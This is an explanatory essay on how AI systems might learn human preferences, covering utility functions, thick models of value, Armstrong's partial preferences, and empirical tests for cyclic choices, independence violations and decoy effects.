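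A defender of utility functions can reply that these evaluations are just inputs to the function. A learner could score an answer for helpfulness and honesty, weight each score and add them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend in this, but object that it oversimplifies concepts such as novelty, that it assumes people can always trade their values off, and that the weights don't show why a person made a particular trade-off. The first objection seems the weakest, because an input to a utility function can itself be the output of a complicated procedure. The second depends on how people behave, and the evidence so far is mixed. People could rank nearly all simple gambles, but some couldn't rank certain possible lives.

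The two main accounts of deeper values disagree about whether a single scale underlies trade-offs. De Font-Reaulx holds that one does, citing neuroscience research that explains motivation as the calculation of expected value in a single basic currency. If that is right, the brain already has a common measure for freedom and security, even if the person can't say which country she prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are usefully compact, and say that any replacement should be too. Their own model requires a learner to infer more than a utility function does, because the learner must recover the evaluations as well as the trade-offs. They concede that people's decisions may not provide enough evidence for this, and suggest that language models could help, since they have learned from text how people use words such as "honest".

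Knowing someone's deeper values might not settle what to do for her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and points out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette now but also want to quit by summer and to make her own decisions. If she asks for a lighter, a learner that knows all this still has to decide which of these preferences should take priority.

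### Partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong also thinks that people's preferences are fragmentary, but he wants to combine the fragments into one utility function, partly because utility functions are likely to remain stable when an AI modifies itself. He looks for the fragments in people's mental models rather than their behaviour, because a theorem he proved with Sören Mindermann shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, even if the learner favours simple explanations.

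In *Partial preferences and models*, he divides the variables that describe a world into foreground variables $y$, which the person is thinking about, and background variables $z$, which she is not. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, such that

$$(y^+, z) \text{ is better than } (y^-, z) \text{ for every } z.$$

Someone deciding whether to walk or run home might consider how tired she is and whether a friend is waiting, while Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe stay in the background. These are irrelevant only while they stay within a normal range, since she would certainly run if Voyager 2 were about to land on her. The background values therefore include her unspoken expectations about the world.

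This definition couldn't express the simple view that a world is better the more people smile, because it compared only two foreground values at a time. *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* replaced it with orderings that can rank any number of worlds, and Armstrong has since revised the definition again.

Armstrong first tried to combine partial preferences by turning each one into a small utility function and adding them up. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose a person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each preference adds a half to the better option and subtracts a half from the worse one. A and B then tie, although she prefers A to B, because A wins two comparisons while B wins three and loses one. If B won one more comparison, it would score higher than A.

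His replacement treats each weight as the distance that a preference tries to put between two options. If preference $i$ has weight $w_i$ and ranks $h_i$ above $g_i$, the combined utility $U$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \big[w_i - (U(h_i) - U(g_i))\big]^2.$$

| Option | Adding up | Minimising, with B set at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
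| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, and the distance from A to C is 4/3. This is a compromise between the direct comparison, which gives 1, and the steps from A to B and B to C, which add up to 2.

The method always produces a utility function, even when the preferences form a cycle. In the first traveller's cycle of hotel rooms, she preferred each room to the one 10 euros cheaper by 1, but preferred the 100-euro room to the 120-euro one by 2. With the 100-euro room set at 0, minimising puts the 110-euro room at −0.6 and the 120-euro room at −1.2. A travel agent now has a best room to book, but only because the utility function reverses two of the traveller's three comparisons. Armstrong would probably look first for the simpler judgments about price and quality behind those comparisons, but somebody would then have to decide how to weigh small price gaps against large ones.

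The formula uses each weight as both the size of the preference and the importance of respecting it. Armstrong thinks that these generally go together in humans, but they can differ. For example, a traveller may be certain that she would rather pay one euro less for the same room, yet care very little about the euro.

A more serious problem arises when no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, because the method then gives both groups the same average utility. A reader of *Toy model piece 1* raised this objection using two partial preferences. One is about how much social connection there is in a world where everyone's basic needs are met, and the other is about how good the safety net is for a person in extreme poverty. No comparison links the two, so the prosperous worlds and the poor ones come out equally good on average. Asking the person to compare one world from each group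 would fix this case, but the learner would need a way to detect that the comparison was missing.

*Full toy model for preference learning* produces a similarly odd result for a simulated robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one anywhere else, so the method gives some positions on the belt a positive value that makes no sense. Armstrong solves this by giving the robot preferences about its own preferences. One of these, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, reduces the weight of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero. A person might likewise disown a craving, and a learner could then give it less weight. This works only if she has a view about the craving and the learner knows that view.

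### Thick models of value

Choices can also reflect addiction, fashion and other people's expectations. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that a person who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for such influences by excluding choices made under addiction, or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that a preference ordering does not determine what counts as full information, so these corrections rely on outside judgments about what is good for people.

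They propose what they call thick models of value, which record how a person's values are connected and restrict what counts as a value. For example, someone may care about honesty because it enables trust, about family as part of a flourishing life, and about health so that she can be there for her children. A utility function can't represent these connections unless it covers an impractically large set of states. De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent the connection between health and children, since good health makes it more likely that she will be there for them. It can't represent the connection between family and flourishing, because family life is part of her flourishing rather than a cause of it.

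Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to restrict what a model counts as a value. One is to exclude aims that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich. Values could also be required to come from a moral situation the person has actually faced, or to be useful from many points of view, as honesty is. Another option is to accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority. A preference ordering can show that someone's priorities have changed, but not whether she has learned something or given in to pressure.

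Their main example is moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what each person pays attention to when choosing, and treats these criteria as values if they are "not merely instrumental". Some people first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have the abortion, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph.

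The change in those answers may show that the interview uncovered what people cared about all along, or that it replaced what they cared about. Someone who thinks the Bible settles the matter might consider obedience to scripture her deepest value, but the method would treat it as a slogan. The difficulty with any rule about what counts as a value, as with Broome's limit on redescribing outcomes, is that somebody has to decide what it excludes. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted, a concern that applies to these interviews too.

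### Evidence about reasons

Models that include a person's values and reasons require more detailed evidence, because different reasons can lead to the same behaviour. Miriam could have been vaccinated because she feared flu, wanted to protect her grandmother or was interested in the bonus. Asking her is the obvious way to find out, but people sometimes invent reasons after the fact and sincerely believe them.

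Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a reason can justify a choice even if it didn't cause it, so an AI that aims to act on justified grounds could still learn from the reasons people give. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what people would endorse. But it weakens the claim that reasons help predict choices in new cases, because a reason that didn't influence the original choice may not influence later ones.

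A learner can, however, test a stated reason against later choices. If Miriam says she wants the vaccine because she fears flu, she should lose interest in it when she learns that she is immune. If she still books an appointment, her explanation was incomplete at best.

Developers could also ask annotators narrower questions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines a principle-specific preference, written $y_1 \succ_c y_0$, meaning that answer $y_1$ follows principle $c$ better than answer $y_0$. It argues that such judgments can be far more objective than overall preferences. For example, judging which answer better avoids helping with illegal activity takes less discretion than judging which is "more harmless". If an annotator prefers an answer that does worse on every principle, then either the list of principles leaves out something she cares about or she has made a mistake.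 In the paper's experiments, though, a language model makes the principle-specific judgments, so those judgments don't directly show what human annotators had in mind.

A direct test would train two learners on the same choices, give one of them people's explanations as well, and compare how well they predict choices between new kinds of options. To make the comparison fair, the other learner would get extra choices that took people as long to make as the explanations took to write. De Font-Reaulx argues from examples and reports no experiment, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". The main result they cite is that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that moral graph elicitation and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is evidence that people accept the method, but they could also accept a flattering account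 of their values that predicts none of their choices.

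## Whether inconsistent choices are noise or structure

Suppose a person takes A over B, B over C and C over A. On the single-scale view, at least one of these choices was a mistake. Alternatively, she may have switched rankings between questions, or her preferences may really form a cycle. A learner has to distinguish these cases because more data will average out mistakes but not a real cycle. Psychologists and economists have argued about this since 1969, mostly over what would count as evidence of a cycle.

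### Tversky's gambles

Tversky published the first evidence of cycles in individual people's choices. In a 1954 experiment, May had found cycles in choices between hypothetical marriage partners, but only after pooling everyone's answers, and a group can produce a cycle even if each member ranks the options consistently. Tversky's participants chose between simple money gambles and between hypothetical job applicants. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who review the dispute, almost all the participants violated weak stochastic transitivity at least once.

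Gambles of this kind trade off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. In a later experiment, Kalenscher and colleagues offered five gambles: 500 dummy dollars with a 29% chance, 475 with 32%, 450 with 35%, 425 with 38% and 400 with 41%. Choices among these gambles can form the same kind of cycle as the first traveller's choices of hotel room, if someone takes the larger prize in each neighbouring pair but prefers the 41% chance of 400 to the 29% chance of 500.

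Observed choice rates are only samples, so they can form a cycle by chance. Someone who answers every question by tossing a coin has roughly a one in four chance of producing a cycle of majorities on any three options. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with likelihood-ratio tests, which measure how much worse a model fits the data when it must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They found a significant violation for only one of his participants. Tversky had also pre-selected the people he tested. *Risky decision making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) reports that several early replications found similar cycles, but more recent attempts did not.

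### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a different objection in 2010 and 2011. Even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a person has cyclic preferences. She may be using a different ranking each time she chooses, as the second traveller does with her three cities.

They proposed testing a condition that every such mixture has to satisfy. Take the three statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". In any ranking without ties, at least one of them is true and at most two are. Averaging over the rankings that a person uses gives

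$$1 \le P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) + P(z \text{ over } x) \le 2.$$

The left half is equivalent to $P(x \text{ over } z) \le P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z)$, which gives the triangle inequality its name. The second traveller's three rates of two-thirds add up to exactly 2, the most the inequality allows. The first traveller's rates for the hotel rooms, 73%, 73% and 88%, add up to 2.34, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues found that many published data sets satisfy the triangle inequality even where they violate weak stochastic transitivity.

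However, a person with a single ranking can fail this test by making mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues imagine someone who ranks x above y and y above z. She makes a mistake 5% of the time when comparing neighbours in this ranking, but 25% of the time when comparing x with z. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. She could make the most mistakes between her best and worst options if those two differ in more ways and are harder to compare.

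The test can also miss a person whose preferences are always cyclic. Suppose she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x in the morning, and has the reverse cycle in the afternoon. Over the day she picks each option half the time in every pair, so the three choice rates add up to 1.5, which passes the test. The rates don't show the cycle because they don't record which choices she made together.

### Separating errors from true preferences

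Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses those combinations of answers. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a session or a block of questions within it. On each question, she gives the answer opposite to her true preference with probability $e$, which is below one half and can differ between questions. If her errors are independent, her two answers to a repeated question disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Birnbaum and colleagues asked 100 people one question in two nearly identical versions, and 35 of them changed their answer, which puts $e$ at about 0.23.

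The same reasoning applies to a whole cycle. A person who produces one by accident is unlikely to repeat the accident, but someone with cyclic preferences should often give the same cycle again. Birnbaum and colleagues looked for repeated cycles among these gambles:

| Gamble | Chances of each prize |
|---|---|
| Best | 90% for $96, 5% for $14, 5% for $12 |
| Middle | 90% for $96, 10% for $12 |
| Worst | 85% for $96, 5% for $90, 10% for $12 |

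The best gamble is the same as the middle one, except that the lower prize is sometimes raised to 14 dollars. The worst is the same as the middle one, except that the higher prize is sometimes cut to 90 dollars. An earlier paper by Birnbaum suggested that people might notice which gamble was better when comparing either of these with the simpler middle one, but miss it when comparing the best with the worst. They would then choose the best over the middle, the middle over the worst, and the worst over the best.

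At first, people chose the worst gamble over the best 64% of the time. In the first block, 13 people gave the predicted cycle in one version of the three questions and 17 in the other, but only 3 gave it in both. The model estimates that 8% of people truly had cyclic preferences in that block (95% confidence interval 0% to 21%). By the last block the estimate was 0%, with an upper limit of 5%. Over the whole experiment, only one of the 100 participants clearly had the cycle. The most common pattern in the first block was a consistent but unwise ranking, with the worst gamble at the top and the middle one at the bottom.

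This is good evidence against one source of cycles, but other gambles produce more of them. Butler and Pogrebna based their gambles on a dice puzzle in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. When Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his own model, 7 of 22 participants showed cyclic patterns at least part of the time.

Birnbaum and colleagues also object that the usual tests of the triangle inequality treat a person's answers as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. In their experiment, 62 people chose a worse gamble over a better one less often in the last block than in the first, and only 17 did so more often. People also repeated whole patterns of answers more often than they would if their answers were independent. These results suggest that the assumption can fail badly when people learn during an experiment, though Regenwetter and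 colleagues have defended it.

### Why choices alone may not be enough

Some models with cyclic preferences predict exactly the same choices as models without them. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove this for a broad class. They start with a person who gives each option $a$ on a menu a value $v_a$, but whose strength of preference for it, $T_a(v)$, depends on the values of all the options. She picks each option with probability

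$$p_a(v) = \frac{T_a(v)}{\sum_b T_b(v)}.$$

This model can fit any choices at all until it has some restriction. Fosgerau and Rehbeck require that when values change, options that gain value gain probability on the whole. For two sets of values $v$ and $w$, this means that $\sum_a (p_a(v) - p_a(w))(v_a - w_a) \ge 0$, and their full condition extends this to longer sequences. They prove that choice probabilities satisfy the condition if and only if some convex cost function $C$ makes them the solution to

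$$\max_p \; \sum_a v_a\, p_a - C(p).$$

In this second model, each option keeps its own value and the person incurs a penalty that depends on how she randomises. In the single-scale view, a similar formula represented the effort of moving away from a default.

The second model can also produce a cycle in the hotel example. If the 100, 110 and 120-euro rooms are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the first traveller, then with an entropy cost she takes each room over the next cheaper one 73% of the time, because the log-odds equal the difference of 1. If comparing the 120 room with the 100 room adds a further cost of $4p$, where $p$ is the probability that she takes the 120 room, her log-odds of taking it are 2 − 4 = −2, so she takes it only 12% of the time. Her cyclic preferences produced these same rates. The extra cost might be part of what she wants or come from how she makes decisions, and her choices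 fit both.

The theorem covers one menu at a time, so the cost can differ between menus, and the example depends on this. If one cost function applied to every pair and treated both options alike, she would take the more valuable room at least half the time, and her majority choices could never form a cycle. A researcher who limits how costs vary can therefore rule out some transitive explanations from choices alone. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude that without such limits, separating the two models requires another kind of data, such as decision times or brain scans.

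### Cycles of fast choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use decision times. People take longer to choose between options they like almost equally, and they make more errors on those choices. If a cycle came from errors, we would expect at least one of its choices to be slow.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first tried this idea on two existing experiments. In one, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices across 20 pairs of lotteries. In the other, by Kalenscher, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a choice fast if a person's average time on that pair was below their median time.

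| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Average number violating weak stochastic transitivity | 19.53 | 47.19 |
| Of these, all choices fast | 10.62 | 42.59 |

By this rough measure, errors are an unlikely explanation for 54% of the violations in the first experiment and 90% in the second. But a choice can be faster than a person's median and still be an error, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a stricter test.

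Let $s$ be how strongly a person favours x over y on one occasion. She picks x if $s$ is positive and y if it is negative, and she decides faster the further $s$ is from zero. Her underlying preference is the average of $s$, which we can write as

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \int_0^\infty \big[\Pr(s > a) - \Pr(s < -a)\big]\, da.$$

Each level $a$ corresponds to a deadline. The first probability is the share of occasions on which she picks x before that deadline, and the second is the share on which she picks y before it. If x is ahead at some deadlines and never behind at any, the average must be positive. The data then reveal a strict preference for x. In terms of choice probabilities and the distributions $F$ of response times, the condition is

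$$P(x \text{ over } y)\,F_{x}(t) \;\ge\; P(y \text{ over } x)\,F_{y}(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

with strict inequality for some $t$. A cycle counts as revealed only if every pair in it passes.

Two people in Kalenscher's experiment illustrate the difference. The first chose a 29% chance of 500 dollars over a 32% chance of 475 in 55% of trials, 475 at 32% over 450 at 35% in 80%, and 450 at 35% over 500 at 29% in 60%. These majorities form a cycle, but the last pair failed the condition, so the cycle might be due to noise. The second chose 400 at 41% over 425 at 38% in 65% of trials, 425 at 38% over 450 at 35% in 90%, and 450 at 35% over 400 at 41% in 60%. All three pairs passed, so this cycle counts as revealed. The triangle inequality leads to the same conclusions here, since the first person's rates add up to 1.95, which is within the limit of 2, and the second's add up to 2.15, which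 exceeds it.

The stricter counts are much lower. In Davis-Stober's data, 19% of an average person's violations of weak stochastic transitivity were revealed cycles, compared with 40% in Kalenscher's. The test revealed a preference on every pair in 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second, and on average 19.2% and 13.8% of these were nontransitive. Multiplying the averages suggests that revealed cycles made up about 4% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, because a pair that fails the test may still belong to a real cycle.

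People in Kalenscher's experiment also differed widely, with the share of nontransitive results ranging from 0% to 50%. Brown and colleagues found that models allowing cycles best described the choices of 7 of the 30 people, while Ranyard and colleagues found that a version of Tversky's additive difference model fitted the choices of 14 of them well.

### What the response-time test assumes

The test works for any distribution of errors, as long as they average zero and their range has no gaps. It also handles some people whose rankings vary. Suppose the cities in each of the second traveller's rankings are worth 2, 1 and 0. When friends or the journey matter most to her, she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by 1. When the weather matters most, she prefers Bangkok by 2. She picks Bangkok less often, but those are her fastest choices, so Bangkok is ahead at the shortest deadlines and the test reveals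 no preference for Cardiff. The same holds for the other two pairs. More generally, the average of several utility functions is another utility function, so a mixture of rankings cannot produce a revealed cycle under the test's assumptions.

This protection depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. Suppose instead that the second traveller only checks which city is higher in her current ranking, and that this takes the same time whatever the gap. Cardiff is then ahead of Bangkok at every deadline, and the majority choices in the other two pairs are also ahead at every deadline. The test would report a cycle even though she always chose from a transitive ranking. The claim by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that no transitive model can explain the revealed cycles therefore covers only models in which stronger preferences produce faster choices.

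A lot of evidence supports that link, but Birnbaum's experiment may contain an exception. One of its questions split the prizes so that the better gamble was easy to spot, and the true-and-error model attributes every wrong answer to error. Wrong answers were faster than right ones, with median times of 7.2 and 11.0 seconds in the first block and 1.5 and 2.7 seconds in the last. These medians compare answers from different people, so they may only show that hasty people make more mistakes. Fast errors would also usually make the response-time test inconclusive, because the test never infers a preference that goes against the majority of a person's choices.

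Sampling error is another concern, because the theorem applies to a person's true distributions and the experiments provide at most 48 choices per pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimate the distributions from these choices and check whether the difference between the two sides changes sign. Someone who is nearly indifferent between three options could pass by chance on all three pairs.

A bias that always pushes in the same direction doesn't average out to zero, so the test counts it as part of the preference. For example, if the first traveller's extra reluctance to take the 120-euro room affects how quickly she decides, response times will reveal a cycle, but they won't show whether she wants to avoid the price or finds the comparison confusing. The test therefore separates stable cycles from random variation, but doesn't establish whether the person would endorse a stable cycle.

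### When a scale fails without a cycle

A single scale can also fit badly when there is no cycle at all. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test for this in data that record how far one option beats another, such as the margin in a basketball game. If $\nu_{ij}$ is the average margin by which $i$ beats $j$, it has a unique decomposition

$$\nu_{ij} = (\mu_i - \mu_j) + c_{ij}.$$

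The linear part $\mu_i - \mu_j$ comes from the best-fitting scale, and the cyclic part $c_{ij}$ is the remainder. With three options, the cyclic part is the same for each step from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, and equals a third of $\nu_{12} + \nu_{23} + \nu_{31}$.

The test fits a scale by least squares and sums the squared differences between the observed and fitted average margins, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Random variation alone produces some misfit, so Singh and Davidov calculate how large the total should be if a scale is correct. The traditional test, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, counts cycles among groups of three items. In a simulation with 30 items and a small cyclic part, the traditional test detected the cyclic part 8% of the time and the new test 82%.

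The new test is more sensitive partly because it doesn't need an actual cycle. The earlier snack data, with rates of 84%, 58% and 61%, show why. Converting these rates to log-odds gives margins that should add up under Bradley-Terry:

| Comparison | Observed | Linear part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| M&M's over fruit | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| KitKat over fruit | 0.45 | 0.96 | −0.51 |

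The cyclic part alone would put KitKat above M&M's, M&M's above fruit and fruit above KitKat. But the linear part puts KitKat above fruit by a larger margin, so the majorities still form a ranking. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the linear part wherever the two conflict. The first traveller's choices of hotel room do form a cycle, because the cyclic part is 4/3 at each step, while the linear gaps are 1/3 between neighbouring rooms and 2/3 between the cheapest and the most expensive.

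The misfit matters to a learner even when there is no cycle. The best-fitting scale for the snacks ranks fruit above M&M's, although people chose M&M's more often when offered only those two. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons also ranks fruit above M&M's.

Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of professional basketball and rejected a single scale in every season. They have no data on human preferences, and they only sketch a version of the test for yes-or-no choices, a version they don't consider fully satisfactory. If developers ran such a test on annotators' comparisons and rejected a single scale, they could conclude that one set of scores doesn't fit the comparisons, but they would need more evidence to conclude that anyone's preferences were cyclic.

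### The dispute over independence

Researchers have a similar argument about the independence axiom, which people must satisfy for their choices between lotteries to measure distances on a utility scale. Suppose someone chooses first between 30 euros for certain and an 80% chance of 40 euros, then between a 25% chance of 30 euros and a 20% chance of 40 euros. The second question divides both chances of winning by four, so an expected utility maximiser who takes the certain 30 euros in the first must take the 25% chance of 30 euros in the second. Many people instead switch to the chance of the larger prize, which economists call the common-ratio effect. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% chose the sure amount in the first question, but 65% chose the chance of the larger prize in the second.

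Economists have often counted any fall in the share of people who choose the smaller prize as evidence of the effect. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024, as Loomes had in 2005, that noise alone can produce such a fall. Suppose a person's utility for the sure 30 euros is 2 units higher than for the gamble, and her choices follow the logistic formula. She then takes the 30 euros 88% of the time. In the second question, all the chances are a quarter as large, so the gap shrinks to 0.5 and she chooses the smaller prize 62% of the time. The rate falls by 26 points even though her utilities satisfy independence.

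Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that this depends on where the noise comes from. The logistic formula adds noise to the value of each lottery as a whole, so the person's preferences at any given moment almost certainly violate independence. If noise instead affects how much she values 30 or 40 euros, dividing the chances by four doesn't change her preference at that moment, and she should choose the smaller prize equally often in both questions. Any fall in how often she chooses it would then be evidence against expected utility.

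McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. Participants first named a certain sum that they valued as much as a given gamble. They then named the sum that would make the two options equally good if the chances of winning the sum and the gamble's prize were both scaled down by the same factor. Under expected utility, the two sums should be equal. The study found large differences between individuals, but no systematic common-ratio effect overall.

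Noise can also bias average valuations. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount, and she names the certain amount she values as much as an 80% chance of 30 euros. Without error, she names $(0.8\sqrt{30})^2$, or 19.20 euros. If her utility for the gamble is too high or too low by 0.4, with equal probability, her average answer rises to 19.36, because squaring magnifies the overestimates more than the underestimates. A second task multiplies both chances of winning by 0.4, so she names the amount for which a 40% chance is worth as much to her as a 32% chance of 30 euros. Without error, she would again name 19.20, but the same error now shifts the square root of her answer by 1 instead of 0.4, and her average rises to 20.20. She appears to show the common-ratio effect although she maximises expected utility.

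Larger errors in the first task would push the difference the other way and could hide a real effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the gamble's chance of winning is above one half, expected utility with suitable risk aversion and symmetric errors is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged that averages can be biased, and also counted how often one valuation exceeded the other. This should happen half the time if the errors are jointly symmetric. But if errors in the two tasks can be correlated in any way, expected utility is compatible with any frequency.

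Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend going back to choices and counting only cases where the majority switches. The logistic example would not count, because 88% and 62% are both majorities for the smaller prize. In 143 experiments collected by Blavatskyy and colleagues, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that the share choosing the smaller prize fell in 79%, but the majority switched in the expected direction in only 41%, and in the opposite direction in 7%. In McGranaghan's choice experiments, the majority switched in each direction 10% of the time.

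The majority test also depends on assumptions about errors. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer the smaller prize in both questions and one-third prefer the larger. Nobody makes a mistake in the first question, but in the second, those who prefer the smaller prize choose it only half the time. Two-thirds of people then choose the smaller prize in the first question and one-third in the second, so the majority switches even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence. McGranaghan and colleagues allow for such errors, and most published results are consistent with expected utility by their criterion.

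Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a criterion this lenient can hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated people who follow prospect theory, and so distort probabilities. The lenient criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. This is a strong argument against relying on the lenient criterion, though its low power doesn't show that the published switches came from preferences. The majority test looks like the better guide, because it seems implausible that people would choose at random in the second question but never make a mistake in the first.

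The 41% figure does not measure how often people violate independence in general. Experimenters usually choose amounts that make the two options close in expected value, because switches are likely there. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances for another simulated person who follows prospect theory, and only 383 produced a switch. In all 383, the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. This may explain why McGranaghan's experiments, which covered a wider range, found fewer switches.

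A learner that uses lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are in value will therefore have most trouble with close decisions. If someone really prefers a sure 30 euros to an 80% chance of 40, then 30 euros must be worth more than 80% of what 40 euros is worth to her. If she also prefers a 20% chance of 40 euros to a 25% chance of 30, then 30 euros must be worth less than 80% of what 40 is worth. The learner will recover one distance or the other, depending on which pair of lotteries it offers her.

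## Whether an option's value changes with the alternatives

If people judge options against each other, their choices may depend on what else is on offer. In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu can never make another option more likely to be chosen, a condition that psychologists call regularity. An experiment with products such as beer and cars refuted regularity in 1982. Five years earlier, Luce had written that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

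### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. In the beer problem, one brand cost 1.80 dollars for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost 2.60 dollars and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost 1.80 dollars and had a rating of 40. It was clearly worse than the cheaper brand, which had the same price and a higher rating, but not clearly worse than the more expensive brand, because it cost less. Other students saw decoys that favoured the more expensive brand.

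Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one raised the share of students choosing the option it resembled by an average of 9 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average effect was 16 points for television sets but only 2 points for lotteries, which the students compared by the prize and the chance of winning it.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Excluding cases where they had first picked the decoy itself, they changed their answers in 109 of 541 choices. In 69 of these, they chose the product the decoy favoured only when the decoy was present, and in 40 only when it was absent. If random switching is equally common in both directions, it explains about 80 of the changes, and the decoy explains the other 29, or 5% of the 541 choices. Huber and colleagues think this effect was small because students remembered their earlier answers.

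A decoy could work by changing how people see the products. The beer decoy widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the 20-point gap between the two original brands look smaller. But a decoy with a rating of 30 widens the range further, and such extreme decoys worked no better. Alternatively, a shopper may look for an easy comparison. The cheap brand is obviously better than the decoy, which gives her a reason to buy the cheap brand without changing how much she expects to enjoy either beer.

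In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme rather than inferior. In one experiment, people split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When another group could also choose an even better camera at $470, 57% chose the $240 one. They may have disliked extremes, but they may also have treated the range of prices as information about what a decent camera costs.

### Products that people can see or taste

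According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the decoy effect seemed large and easy to replicate until several studies cast doubt on its scope. In one of these, *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that decoys typically have no effect when people taste the drinks they are choosing between, or when a photograph shows the quality of a hotel room. Their explanation is that tastes and photographs don't support the comparisons that the effect depends on. It is easy to see that a rating of 40 is below 50, but harder to see that one photographed room is slightly worse than another.

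Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that these failures are unsurprising. A decoy makes little difference if people care much more about something else, or if they don't notice that it is inferior. He argued that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the features.

In 2014, Huber and colleagues also listed conditions under which they would expect a decoy to work, such as people not already having a strong preference between the original options. *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, by Rath et al., reports that Trendl and colleagues then met all these conditions in an experiment with films and found an effect of exactly zero. Rath et al. suggest that such failed replications may have lacked decoys that were truly worse than one option but not the other.

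Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they make the effect much narrower. People choosing a film rarely find one that is similar to another but worse in every respect. A learner should allow for decoys when it observes choices from price lists, but would probably gain little from doing so when it observes choices of films.

### Testing for context with two options

Context can matter even with only two options, because people may compare them directly instead of valuing each separately. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

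*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reprints one of the problems. Machine A pays 26 dollars with a 95% chance and loses 1 dollar otherwise. Machine B pays 21 dollars with a 95% chance and 23 dollars otherwise. Machine A has the higher average payoff, at 24.65 dollars against 21.10, but machine B is safer. The 14,711 participants were American workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, who received 10% of their winnings as a bonus.

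Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the share of people who chose each gamble. They designed each network so that it could only learn theories of a certain kind:

- **Expected value** adds up the payoffs $x_i$ weighted by their probabilities $p_i$, giving $V = \sum_i x_i p_i$.
- **Expected utility** uses $V = \sum_i u(x_i)p_i$. A small network learns the curve $u$, but it sees only one payoff at a time, so nothing else can affect that payoff's utility.
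- **Prospect theory** uses $V = \sum_i u(x_i)\pi(p_i)$. Another small network learns $\pi$, which turns each stated probability into a decision weight.
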